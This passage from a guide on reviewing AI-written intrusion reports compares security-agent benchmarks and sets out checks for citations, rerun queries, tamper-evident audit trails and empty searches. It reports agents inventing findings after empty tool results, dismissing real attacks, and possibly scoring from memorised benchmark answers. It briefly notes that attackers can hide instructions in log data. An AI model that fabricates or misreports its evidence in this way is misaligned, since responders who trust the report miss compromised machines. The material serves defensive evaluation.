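### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In AuditBench, models explained real attacks fairly accurately but raised many false alarms. In the Android study, models reported every required fact but also produced more than a hundred unsupported claims from a single phone. Several differences in method explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

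The AuditBench explanation scores cover only cases in which the model was right about the attack. Das and colleagues scored whole reports, including anything the models added to the required facts. The units also differ, since a long explanation with one unsupported detail can still earn 4 out of 5, while a claim-by-claim count records that detail as an error.

The two studies also measure different things, since Das and colleagues asked whether the supplied evidence supported a claim, while Anand and colleagues compared each explanation with an account of the attack that drew on their own notes of the steps they had carried out. An explanation that matched those notes could be true even if the log lines did not support it. The false alarm rates also do not apply to the phone reports, because the models that wrote those reports received reviewed records and did not have to pick an attack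 out of ordinary activity.

Together, the results give reviewers reason not to treat an accurate account of the central attack as evidence for the report's other claims, or a fluent explanation as evidence that an attack took place.

### Newer measurements on intrusion reports

In *LEGION*, Amouyal and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with five ways of organising the agent. Its reports contained 91 to 96 per cent of the expected findings and 82 to 88 per cent of the true indicators of compromise, but only 61 to 72 per cent of the indicators they listed belonged to the attack. Tripling the amount of suspicious-looking harmless activity barely changed this. The benchmark doesn't check citations, so it can't show how many of the wrong indicators came from real log records.

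With other models, the share of correct indicators ranged from 40 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both working as teams of specialised agents. Claude's reports contained 91 per cent of the expected findings and Gemini's only 37 per cent, so judging either model by its better score alone would be badly misleading.

APTInvestBench measures support directly, but for attack actions rather than claims. On average across eleven models and seven levels of log coverage, the agents' queries returned sufficient evidence for 44.3 per cent of the actions that the logs could establish, but the citations in their reports supported only 25.0 per cent. With all logs available, GPT-6 Astra's queries returned sufficient evidence for 80.3 per cent of these actions.

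Wang and colleagues also counted how often the reports cited ordinary background records as part of the incident. On one shared set of cases, GPT-5.5 did so 163 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 30 times and GPT-6 Astra never. Such a citation can be legitimate context, so these are not error counts. Still, the difference between models is a good reason not to apply AuditBench's rates for 2025 models to newer ones.

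*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) counted unsupported claims in incident reports written by a system that turns an attack detector's output into prose. When the input was loosely organised, 32 per cent of the claims were unsupported. The figure fell to 8 per cent with structured evidence, stricter instructions and an automatic check.

The model was Llama 2 13B, from 2023, so neither rate describes current systems. A claim counts as supported if it agrees with the detector, which may be wrong. The automatic check accepts any report in which at least 80 per cent of claims are supported. The evaluation uses the same score, so part of the improvement comes from selecting reports by that score. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with 83 per cent, so about one claim in six is unsupported.

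None of these studies gives the share of unsupported claims in intrusion reports that a current frontier agent writes from its own searches. A security team can estimate that share for its own agent by splitting a sample of past reports into individual claims and labelling each one as supported or unsupported.

### Five kinds of error

The labels tell a reviewer whether a claim stands. To correct one that doesn't, the reviewer also needs to know how it went wrong.

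| Error | What happened | In the invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | A number, name, event or source appears nowhere in the evidence | None; "412 MB" in C4 would be one |
| Real record given a wrong meaning | The record exists but shows a different kind of event | C3 |
| Overstated result | The record establishes part of the claim, and the rest goes further | C4 |
| Invented linking step | The claim joins events through a connection that no record shows | C6 |
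| Omission | The report leaves out a relevant event | A1 |

An invented value is the easiest of these to catch, because comparing values in the four-step citation check exposes it. The claim also needs the most drastic correction, since none of the invented detail can stay.

When a model misinterprets a record, the citation still works and the values still match. In one APTInvestBench run, the report cited a local command that used curl, an ordinary tool for fetching web content. It described this as server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider tricks a server into making requests. The record showed only someone running a command on the machine. C3 is the same kind of error, a file write interpreted as password theft. The reviewer should ask what else could have produced the record. For upd.exe, an ordinary software update could have.

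An overstated result can usually be reduced to what the record shows. Wang and colleagues describe a report of a program contacting an outside address every ten minutes, an interval typical of malware awaiting instructions. The two connections cited as evidence were almost 75 minutes apart. The contact was real and could stay in the report, but the claim about its timing had to be removed. Likewise, C4 can be reduced to the statement that 212 MB left FILE-02.

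Linking steps are harder to check because they often have no citation of their own. To support C6, the logs would have to show an email arriving, j.ortega opening its attachment, and Word starting PowerShell from that document. P1 shows only that PowerShell started. The story sounds likely because many intrusions begin this way, and a model trained on many such accounts can add the missing steps without any evidence from this network.

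The APTInvestBench results suggest that agents rarely document such connections fully. Across the eleven models, citations were sufficient for 42.8 per cent of actions that a single record could establish, but for only 11.6 per cent of those that needed a fixed pair of records. When a report links events with words such as "then", "through" or "which allowed", reviewers should ask for a record of the connection itself. If none exists, the link should be listed as a hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra did this in its report on the APT27 case, where it left open whether a particular web request had created the malicious file.

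### Looking for what the report omits

A method that invents fewer events can also omit more evidence. Phan and colleagues compared their system with fixed templates, which insert values into prepared sentences. The templates had the lowest rate of invented events, at 5.2 per cent, but their rate of missing critical evidence was 22.5 per cent.

Some attacks are especially easy to leave out. In LEGION, when an employee who had resigned downloaded large numbers of files, the agents' reports contained only 52 to 72 per cent of the expected findings, depending on how the researchers had organised the agent. Every sign-in was valid and every access permitted, so the unusual volume of downloads was the only sign of theft. An agent can also omit an entire attack by wrongly dismissing the alert.

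Other omissions happen after the search has found the evidence. In a reconstruction of an intrusion involving the Spyder malware, one query returned 22 records that together established five attack actions, including the delivery of the malicious program. The report's citations supported none of the five. Wang and colleagues checked 38 such cases in one agent framework and confirmed that in 25 of them the saved query results contained the complete evidence. The report cited none of the relevant records in 13 of those 25 cases and only some of them in the other 12.

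A reviewer can find this kind of omission by listing the records that the agent retrieved but did not cite. If the queries in the invented incident returned A1, it will be on that list. If they did not, the reviewer has to search for it. Because the report places the start of the intrusion at 09:14:33 on j.ortega's computer, the reviewer could query the account's sign-ins from earlier that morning.

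That query would change how readers interpret the report. A1 shows j.ortega's account signing in from an unfamiliar address 17 minutes before Word started PowerShell. The sign-in may be harmless, since people travel and change internet providers. But it could also mean the intruder already had the password, in which case the phishing email in C6 may never have existed. Without A1, the report gives readers no reason to consider that possibility.

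## Saving and rerunning the queries behind a finding

C5, the claim that no host except FILE-02 contacted 198.51.100.23, cites Q1, a query that returned nothing. A reviewer has no log record to open, so they have to rerun Q1 to check the claim. Likewise, a reviewer can check a count such as "286 failed sign-ins" only by rerunning the search that produced it, because the count summarises many records.

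### The saved entry for Q1

A *rerunnable query* is a saved search with its exact text, time range and data source, so that another person can run it again. This is Q1, written in SQL, a common query language:

```
SELECT time, host, destination, bytes
FROM network_connections
WHERE destination = '198.51.100.23'
  AND host <> 'FILE-02'
  AND time >= :start AND time < :end
ORDER BY time
LIMIT 50
```

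The query finds connections to the outside address from any host except FILE-02 (the sign <> means "not equal to") and returns the first 50 in order of time. The software replaces :start and :end with actual times when it runs the query. The saved entry holds the rest:

| Item | Value saved for Q1 |
|---|---|
| Query text | as above |
| Parameters | start = 3 March 2026, 09:00:00; end = 3 March 2026, 10:00:00 |
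| Time zone | UTC |
| Data source | the table network_connections in the company's SIEM |
| Row limit | 50 |
| Returned rows | none; SHA-256 of the result file begins e3b0c442 |
| Errors | none |
| Time of execution | 3 March 2026, 11:30:12 UTC |

The software that runs the queries should write this entry. A model that misreports a result could also misreport the query behind it.

The parameters matter because query text often contains gaps. Eilertsen and colleagues' software runs every search with the condition "ts BETWEEN ? AND ?", which could refer to any half hour until someone supplies the two times. A query's name is an even weaker record. The example plan in their paper includes a query called "timeline_alerts", which isn't in the paper's list of prepared queries, so a reader would have to search the published code to learn what it did.

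Relative times cause a similar problem. Elastic, which sells SIEM software, has published a query its security team uses to close alerts. The query searches for a low-risk sign-in during the 24 hours before it runs. Running it again two days later searches a different day, so the entry needs the start and end times that the software calculated.

The entry needs to state the query's time zone, because a different zone can change the result. If a reviewer's software is set one hour behind UTC and treats Q1's times as local, it will search from 10:00 to 11:00 UTC and return N2, the record of HR-03's connection. The entry also needs a field for errors, because a failed search returns no records, just like a successful search that finds no matches.

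Saving the returned rows is better than saving only their hash. A hash shows whether two results are identical, but not what changed if they differ. It also depends on the order of the rows, so the software should sort them before hashing. The hash for Q1 is almost useless because it begins with e3b0c442, as the SHA-256 hash of any empty file does.

### Repeating a result is not establishing a claim

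Suppose the reviewer reruns Q1 the next morning with the saved values, and it again returns zero rows without an error. This is good evidence that the agent reported the result correctly and that this table holds no matching record for that hour. But C5 has no time limit, and N2 shows HR-03 contacting the address at 10:12:40, after the hour Q1 covers.

The same is true of searches that return results. A query for large outgoing transfers from FILE-02 would return N1 with the same 212 MB every time, but never the file names needed for C4. The rerun replaces only the first steps of the citation check, and someone still has to judge whether the result establishes the sentence.

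### Why an honest rerun can differ

A reviewer who gets a different result may suspect that the agent invented the first one. Before concluding that, they should rule out ordinary causes, two of which follow from how a log store changes over time. Let *s*(*r*) be the time when the SIEM stored record *r*, and *d*(*r*) the time when it deletes that record. A query that runs at time *t* can return only

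*R*(*t*) = {*r* : *r* matches the query and *s*(*r*) ≤ *t* < *d*(*r*)}

The query matches on the time of the event, which may be much earlier than *s*(*r*). For example, a laptop that is offline at 09:50 may send its logs hours later. If the SIEM stored a record of a 09:50 connection at 13:05, Q1 would return zero rows at 11:30 and one row that afternoon, and both results would be correct. If the SIEM keeps each record's storage time, the reviewer can test for this by restricting the rerun to records stored by 11:30:12. This is the main reason to save the time of execution.

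Organisations delete some logs much sooner than others because of their volume, and one condition in APTInvestBench applies a separate retention window to each log source. Once a record is deleted, a genuine finding can look like an invented one. Saving a copy of the rows solves this, but saving a hash helps only if somebody else kept the rows.

Changes to field names are harder to notice. If an upgrade renames "destination" to "dest_ip", some products will report an error, but others will return zero rows because nothing matches the missing field. Q1 returned zero rows the first time, so this failure would look like a successful repetition. The reviewer should check that the fields still exist before accepting the second zero.

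The way data is imported can also change query results. *CT0*, a 2026 paper on a language model for security work, tested its model on a published collection of security logs, importing every column as text and adding a suffix to column names that differed only in capital letters. A query written for the original tables may fail or behave differently after these changes. As text, "9" comes after "10", so a search for transfers above a certain size could return the wrong rows.

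Many agents also receive truncated output. Eilertsen and colleagues' software returns at most five rows per search. In the paper's example, the model's query sorts half an hour of network events by time and takes the first few, so the model sees at most the five earliest. *CT0* allows 50 rows and 18,000 characters. If a query has a limit but no fixed sort order, the database may correctly return different rows each time. The entry should therefore also give the total number of matches.

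### Rerunning the agent

Rerunning Q1 repeats one search, while rerunning the agent starts a new investigation in which the model may run different queries, read different records and reach a different conclusion.

Eilertsen and colleagues measured this variation by running each of their four models 100 times on identical input. In one test, the logs came from a half hour without any attack, so the correct verdict was "benign". Google's Gemma 3 27B answered "benign" 52 times and "uncertain" 48 times. At those rates, two runs agree only about half the time (0.52² + 0.48² ≈ 0.50), so a reviewer could not reliably confirm a verdict by rerunning this agent.

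Agreement between runs can also mislead. On the same logs, GPT-5-mini asked for a second round of searches in 98 of 100 runs but answered "uncertain" in all 100, so it never reached the correct verdict. Both models are small by current standards, and the test used a single invented alert, so the rates may not carry over to newer agents.

APTInvestBench offers indirect evidence from longer investigations. Wang and colleagues compared separate runs on the same incidents, first with all logs available and then with only the logs from individual computers. They counted only attack actions that both sets of logs could establish. Of the actions with sufficient citations in the first reports, 35.5 per cent lacked them in the second. Newly supported actions made up for most of this loss, so the overall share with sufficient citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Some actions lost support even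 when the records that could establish them were the same in both runs. But the agents had different logs to search around those records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

To repeat an agent's run as closely as possible, a team needs a record of the model version, the active prompt templates and the settings that control how varied the answers are, as well as the queries. Even with all of these, the agent's output may vary. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an invented case in which a bank has to find the same details to investigate bad advice from its mortgage chatbot. They write that in many organisations such details are scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads.

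A reviewer should test a finding by rerunning its saved queries. A second run of the agent is more useful for catching anything the first run missed, and its findings also need checking.

### Prepared queries and queries the model writes

Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow combines a keyword search, one query that the model may write itself, and prepared queries that a person wrote and tested in advance. The prepared queries rank the most frequent alert types, the addresses that cause the most alerts, the machines that receive them and the web pages involved.

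Prepared queries are easier to review than queries the model writes. Because "top_src_alerts" does the same thing in every report, a reviewer who has learned what it does only needs to check the parameters. With a model-written query, the reviewer has to read the whole query each time. But writing its own queries lets the model follow leads nobody anticipated, such as an address that turned up a minute earlier.

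The software restricts the model to a single search of one table, with a row limit and no commands that change data. The software adds the time range. These rules prevent damage and excessive output, but not badly chosen conditions. Q1 would meet them with little change, even though its window is too short for C5.

The evaluation gives only partial guidance on whether prepared queries or the model's own are better. With the full workflow, most runs on the attack logs reached the correct verdict. On the quiet half hour, the share of correct runs was 89 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, 85 for Qwen3 30B, 52 for Gemma and zero for GPT-5-mini, though only 2 of the 400 runs wrongly reported an attack. Eilertsen and colleagues compared this workflow with a version that had no follow-up searches, so the results don't show how much each kind of query contributed.

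Elastic's policy is to use a query instead of a model whenever a query can settle the question. Queries return the same answer on the same data, can be inspected by other people, run fast, and incur no model charges. A model can invent facts, reason differently from one run to the next, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data. For alerts that involve an internet address, Elastic's software runs up to 16 prepared queries, and a single match closes the alert without any model call. Models investigate the remaining alerts after further prepared queries have collected background from more than 20 data sources. Elastic, describing its own product, says the system cut the time for an investigation from 30 minutes to under three.

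An error in a prepared query also affects every alert the query handles, which is a good reason to review it more strictly than a query the model uses once. For example, the sign-in query that Elastic published matches on the address but not the account, so an alert about a stolen account could close because a colleague in the same office had signed in safely. Elastic's engineers can limit this risk by choosing which checks apply to each detection rule.

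The policy is also a useful guide for claims. The agent can run a query to check whether any other host contacted 198.51.100.23 in a given period, and it should state the query and its result. But it can't use a query to determine whether the transfer in C4 was theft, because that depends on what the company had permitted.

### ExCyTIn-Bench and what answer scores leave out

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write their own security queries. The researchers simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 tables. They then built a graph linking each alert to the accounts, addresses and files it mentions. For each question, they chose two alerts, used the first as background and asked for an item connected to the second. They produced 7,542 questions this way and used 589 of them for testing.

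The agent doesn't know how the tables are organised and has to find out by querying them. It can take up to 25 steps before it submits an answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit if it contains results from the steps that lead to the correct one. Let a solution have *n* steps, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the submitted answer contains the result of step *i* and 0 if it does not. The partial credit is

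*r* = Σ 0.4ⁿ⁻ⁱ *c*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to *n* − 1

The last step before the answer is thus worth 0.4, and the one before that 0.16. Because the average reward of 0.606 includes partial credit, the agent answered at most 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly.

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved that score, the highest in the 2026 version of the paper. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported 56.3 per cent as the best result from special prompting techniques. Wu and colleagues obtained that figure with the older GPT-4o by allowing up to three attempts and using the benchmark's own score, which a real investigator would not have, to decide whether the agent should try again.

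These numbers are out of date, since the leading models in the table are from 2025. Later papers that reuse the questions often change the rules. *CT0*, for example, uses 84 of the questions, allows six queries and requires an exact match, so its results can't be compared with 0.606.

In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents running newer frontier models on a similar exercise, 31 questions from Boss of the SOC. In this public competition, contestants search the logs of a fictional company after a website defacement and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4 per cent.

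These scores overstate the agents' investigative skill. For 23 of the questions, the agents also received background from earlier questions. More seriously, when Kassianik and colleagues took away the tools, some models could still give many of the answers. The competition dates from 2017, so its questions and answers may be in the models' training data. An agent that remembers an answer can write a plausible query afterwards and get the same score as one that found the answer by running queries.

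Models do much worse when they aren't given a question. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) has agents hunt for attacks in raw logs. No model passed, and the best one met the required standard for 5 of 13 types of attacker activity. Writing an intrusion report is closer to this task than to answering set questions, because the agent has to decide what to look for.

Even a sound benchmark score covers only the final answer. In one ExCyTIn-Bench example, the task is to find an account's security identifier. The reference solution finds a user ID and then looks up the identifier. GPT-4o instead went from the sign-in logs to two email logs, found a message ID there and used that to reach the identifier. Both routes earn full marks, which is reasonable for a test of problem solving, but a reviewer needs to know which records the answer came from and whether those records establish it.

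*CT0* also checks that each correct answer appeared somewhere in the results of the agent's queries. This rules out answers from memory alone, though the paper notes that it doesn't prove the reasoning was sound. An address can appear in a result for reasons unrelated to the question. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in databases, reports that more accurate agents don't necessarily give fewer correct answers that lack support.

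In an extreme case from Eilertsen and colleagues' tests, Gemma, without any follow-up searches, called the half hour with the attack "benign" in all 100 runs. It also called the quiet half hour "benign" in all 100 runs, so it would look perfect if judged on those logs alone.

Answer scores also don't measure how well an agent decides whether to dismiss or escalate an alert, which a SOC has to do. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that ExCyTIn-Bench tests whether an agent can answer an investigation question, not whether it can make this decision.

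### Detecting changes to the saved trail

Saved queries are useful only if nobody has altered them since. Suppose someone realises that Q1 stopped at 10:00 and edits the entry so that the search appears to run until 11:00. The empty result would then seem to cover the time of N2. To detect such edits, software can link the entries in a *hash chain*. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the saved entries in order, and *h*₀ a fixed starting value. For each entry the software calculates

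*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where ‖ means that the two texts are joined. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and on all the earlier ones. If someone changes *e*₂, then *h*₂ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

This example replaces SHA-256 with a simple rule that multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. With a starting value of 1 and the entries 4, 10 and 7, the chain is 11, 87, 16. If someone changes the second entry from 10 to 11, the chain becomes 11, 88, 23, so the edit is detectable from the final value. A forger could easily adjust the third entry to get back to 16 under this rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

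A forger who can rewrite the whole file can still recalculate the chain from the altered entry onwards. The team therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach, such as with an outside party. The team can also use that copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end. This method makes a trail *tamper-evident*, which means people can detect changes but not necessarily prevent them.

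Ojewale and colleagues define an audit trail as a tamper-evident, time-ordered record of technical events and of the decisions and approvals that people made. They developed this design for the whole life of a language model, from training data to deployment, but a log of an agent's queries can follow it too. Few systems seem to do so. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records among the systems in their survey of agent traces. They also treat protection against changes as a separate property from evidential support.

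Q1 shows why the two are separate. If nobody changes the saved trail, every hash will match, and the reviewer can be confident that the agent searched from 09:00 to 10:00 and found nothing. The chain would protect a better search equally well, and C5 is false whichever search the agent ran. The chain also covers only what the software saved. If the agent ran a second query that returned N2 and the software never saved it, the chain would still verify without a gap.

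## Findings that rest on empty searches

One record is enough to establish C1. C5 is the claim that no host except FILE-02 contacted 198.51.100.23. To establish it, the reviewer needs to know that the SIEM would hold a record of such a connection from any machine in the company, and that the agent's search would have returned that record.

Claims of this kind limit what responders fix. If a report states that the intruder used only one account and reached only two machines, responders will reset one password and clean two machines, and any third compromised machine will stay in use.

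Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define when the absence of a record justifies the answer "no". Let *S*(*q*) be the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) the scope of the evidence. If nothing in the evidence supports "yes", then "no" is justified only when

the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*), and *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*)

If the search didn't cover everything the question asks about, the answer is "unknown". In their example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from a full index of the conference, the answer is "no". The top 20 results of a keyword search can't justify that answer because they leave out other papers. A full index of the main track can't either, because the question is about all tracks. Q1 is limited in the same way as the main-track index, since it covers only one hour and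 an empty result doesn't rule out events outside that hour.

Bayes' rule shows how far an empty search should lower a suspicion. Let *p* be the probability that the activity happened, as the reviewer judged it before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would have returned a record of it. Assuming that the search returns nothing when the activity did not happen, the probability after an empty result is

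*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the probability that the activity occurred, *p*, is 0.2 before the search. If the search had a 95% chance of finding the activity (*d* = 0.95), an empty result lowers that probability to about 0.01. With an even chance (*d* = 0.5), an empty result lowers it only to about 0.11. If the relevant machines never sent their logs to the SIEM, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 0.2. A reviewer can seldom put a number on *d*, but can usually find out whether it is close to zero.

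### Searches that fail without an error

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a design proposal without a controlled experiment, gives each required piece of evidence one of four states: resolved (the lookup returned a value), empty match (the lookup worked but found nothing), lookup error, or stale. Under this design, software must never turn an empty match or an error into a default such as "zero" or "no". Whether an empty match counts as a real negative depends on the source's coverage.

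Errors are easier to deal with than empty results because the software can report them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes signalled failures, such as a timeout, from unsignalled ones, in which a tool reports success but returns empty or damaged content.

A service can misinterpret a query without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial directory of people for the seniority "vp" and got 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned none, and the service reported success both times. When they gave language models tasks likely to cause such mistakes, 94 runs ended with zero rows. In 41 per cent of these, the model wrongly told the user that there were no matches, and in 12 per cent it invented a figure. The models tried another search term in only 11 runs, and none of those recovered the missing results.

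Li and colleagues disclose a tie to the company that relayed their queries. Their tasks also used business data and terms that they had picked because models were likely to get them wrong, so 41 per cent isn't an estimate for SIEM searches. But the same mistake is easy to make in a SIEM. Some software writes 198.51.100.23 as ::ffff:198.51.100.23, its form in the newer address format, IPv6. If the network table used that form, Q1 would match nothing and give no error.

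Agents sometimes make up an answer when a search returns nothing. In one test in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents did this in 19.8 per cent of runs after a tool returned a valid but empty response. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the report with the search's saved row count.

### The coverage test

A reviewer can test an empty result with four questions:

1. Was the source collecting records from the relevant machines at the time?
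2. Would the source have recorded this kind of activity?
3. Did the search cover every host and the whole period in the claim?
4. Does the same query find an event that is known to exist?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the empty result cannot support the claim as written. The claim may still be true, so the verdict is "undecidable" unless another record contradicts it.

The reviewer can check for missing logs by counting the records from each machine in each hour. A machine with no records may have been switched off, or the company may never have connected it to the SIEM. A sudden gap on a busy server is more worrying, because an intruder may have stopped the logging. *SherAgent* lists other causes of missing records, including filters that wrongly drop or merge large volumes of file activity, and virtual or external devices whose logs nobody collects.

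In one APTInvestBench condition, Wang and colleagues removed enough records to break every witness for a chosen attack action and left the rest of the incident in place. An agent could search that log store perfectly and still find no proof of the action, even though it was part of the attack.

The second question is separate because a working source may never record the activity the agent searched for. Suppose the agent searched FILE-02's logs for programs reading payroll files and found none. That result would count against C4 only if an administrator had turned on logging of access to individual files, which Windows doesn't otherwise record. IBM's *Disk forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* describes such logs as often disabled.

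The reviewer answers the third question by comparing the claim with the saved query. "No host" includes laptops and servers in other offices, and "never" includes the time before the alert. This check also applies to searches that a row limit cut short, since an agent that read the first five of 3,000 connections has no evidence about the other 2,995.

The fourth question tests whether the query works. Li and colleagues used a similar control, running each search with a value they knew the service accepted before trying a variant. For Q1, the reviewer can delete the condition that excludes FILE-02 and rerun the query, which should now return N1, the 212 MB transfer. If it doesn't, the address format, a field name or the time zone is probably wrong, and the original zero result can't support the finding.

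### C5 fails the test

Suppose the reviewer applies the test to C5 and gets these results:

| Question | Result for C5 |
|---|---|
| Was the source collecting? | Yes, every host has network records between 09:00 and 10:00 |
| Would it have recorded the activity? | Yes, for direct connections |
| Did the search cover the claim? | No, Q1 covers one hour and C5 has no time limit |
| Does the query find a known event? | Yes, it returns N1 without the FILE-02 exclusion |

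The second answer is conditional because many companies route web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections for other machines. At those companies, the network table would list the proxy as the destination, so the reviewer would have to search the proxy's log for 198.51.100.23.

The third answer is enough to reject C5 as written. Q1 starts at 09:00, after the unfamiliar sign-in in A1, and ends at 10:00, an hour and a half before the agent ran it. When the reviewer extends the search to 08:00 through 11:30, it returns N2, which refutes C5. If the longer search had also returned nothing, it would have supported C5 only for those three and a half hours.

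A corrected report could state: "Between 09:00 and 10:00 UTC on 3 March, the network table contains direct connections to 198.51.100.23 only from FILE-02. HR-03 connected to that address at 10:12:40." N2 doesn't prove that the intruder controlled HR-03, but responders who relied on C5 would have had no reason to examine that host.

Stating the source and period also makes "no evidence" less ambiguous. The security company Rapid7 (2015) pointed out that, in a public statement about a breach, the phrase can mean either that investigators have plenty of data and found little, or that the organisation collected no data.

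### Whether models notice incomplete evidence

Min and colleagues tested whether language models can tell "no" from "unknown". They wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. Within each pair, only the coverage of the evidence differed, while the question and listed facts stayed the same. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" in 37.2 per cent of the cases where the right answer was "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8 per cent and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0 per cent.

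The models did better when the evidence was complete but covered too narrow a scope, as in Q1, than when it was partial. Claude Haiku answered "no" to both members of a pair 13.3 per cent of the time when the second member's evidence had too narrow a scope, and 67.9 per cent of the time when that evidence was partial. Cases were hardest when only the type of source implied that the list was incomplete.

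Stricter instructions mostly replaced one error with another. When the prompt stated the rule and told Qwen to check its own answer, wrong "no" answers fell to 8.8 per cent, but Qwen answered "unknown" in 42.3 per cent of the cases where the evidence did justify "no". All three models are small, and larger ones may do better. The results still support having the query software attach the period, the hosts covered and any row limit to every result, because a model can tell little from the rows alone about what is missing.

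### Missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, measures what happens when agents can close alerts after finding nothing. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of logs from a simulated attack into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent receives one alert, searches the live log store and decides whether to dismiss or escalate it. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 match a labelled step in the attack.

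The researchers tested GPT-4.1 in five configurations. Direct-Prompt makes up to three tool calls before deciding. ReAct makes up to five, choosing each search after seeing the last result. Self-Consistency runs three of these investigations and takes a majority vote, while Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification also have the model review its own decision. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, had the best overall score but still dismissed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The worst approach dismissed 70.2 per cent.

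Agents dismissed attacks far more often when none of their searches returned a record:

| Approach | Attacks dismissed, no records returned | Attacks dismissed, at least one search returned records |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |

The other two approaches dismissed at least 88 per cent of attacks when their searches found nothing. An empty search changed the dismissal rate for harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the agents dismissed nearly all of them anyway.

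An alert that gives the agent little to search for may also look less suspicious, so these figures don't prove that empty results caused the dismissals. But some evidence suggests they contributed. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain why it missed more attacks.

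A reasonable search can return almost nothing, as it did for one missed attack in a separate test of AIDA, a multi-agent system that the researchers designed. The intruder was guessing the names of folders on a website, and the agent searched for the exact path in the alert. The intruder had tried that path only once, so the search returned only the original alert. A search for the sender's address would probably have revealed the other guesses.

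Empty searches explain only part of the problem. Across the five approaches, agents wrongly dismissed an attack in 602 investigations. They had retrieved no records in 211 of these and at least one record in the other 391.

Agents also didn't consistently search more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. Depending on the approach, the number of tool calls before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. Four of the five approaches made fewer searches that returned records before dismissals than before escalations. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. A SOC would want the opposite, because a person will look at an escalated alert but may never see a dismissed one.

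### Two calculations from the published counts

The paper doesn't calculate how often dismissals after empty searches were correct, but it gives the counts. Across the five approaches, 937 of these dismissals were correct and 211 were wrong, which makes 81.6 per cent correct. Harmless alerts made up 82.0 per cent of the sample, so someone who dismissed alerts at random would have been right about as often.

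An agent that is right about 82 per cent of the alerts it dismisses may do worse than random dismissal in a real SOC, where attacks can be a far smaller share of alerts. That share also depends on which product raises the alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) uses the same simulated scenario and reports 7,661 attack alerts among 23,116 from Wazuh, but only 44 among 9,186 from Suricata, a network monitoring tool. A SOC should therefore compare an agent's accuracy on dismissed alerts with the share of harmless alerts in its own data.

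Of the 225 attack alerts in the sample, 187 came from Wazuh's rule 31101, which reports a web server's 400 errors (replies to requests that the server rejected), and 33 came from rule 31151, which reports repeated errors from one source. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample, so software that escalated only alerts from these two rules would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts, or 97.8 per cent, with no false alarms. Its F1 score, the paper's main measure, would have been 0.989, against 0.744 for Direct-Prompt and 0.958 for AIDA.

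That shortcut comes from looking at the answers, so nobody could have relied on it beforehand. On most websites, broken links and faulty programs cause the same kind of error, so the two rules would also produce harmless alerts. But the calculation shows that the sample is a weak test of general investigative skill. It mainly tests whether GPT-4.1 recognises website scanning, since only five of the sample's attack alerts come from later or different activity. The 40.4 per cent is therefore not a share of successful break-ins. An analyst might reasonably close an alert about one rejected web request, although here it belonged to a larger attack.

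The paper discloses that the attack alerts are concentrated in two web-server rules, but it doesn't compare the agents with software that uses only the rule number, or discuss what the concentration means for its results. It acknowledges that tests on independently collected logs are still needed. A second simulated scenario has more varied attacks, but the researchers ran only AIDA on it, so the comparison of the five approaches uses only the first scenario. Each approach investigated each alert once. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

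Before testing an agent on a SOC's past alerts, the SOC can measure how many of those alerts it could sort correctly using the rule number alone. If it could sort nearly all of them this way, a high score is weak evidence that the agent can investigate.

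## Checks by fixed rules and by a second model

The citation check, the query reruns and the coverage test all take a reviewer's time, so designers try to automate some of this work. They can write a program that applies fixed rules, have the model that wrote the report review it, or have a separate model review it with access to the evidence but not the first model's reasoning.

| Checker | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that remain |
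|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | Structured data, such as citations, time ranges or planned actions | A pass or a specific violation, the same on every run | Anything no rule covers, and false facts in the input |
| The same model | Its own searches, reasoning and conclusion | The same conclusion or a changed one | Its original misreadings, plus correct conclusions it wrongly changes |
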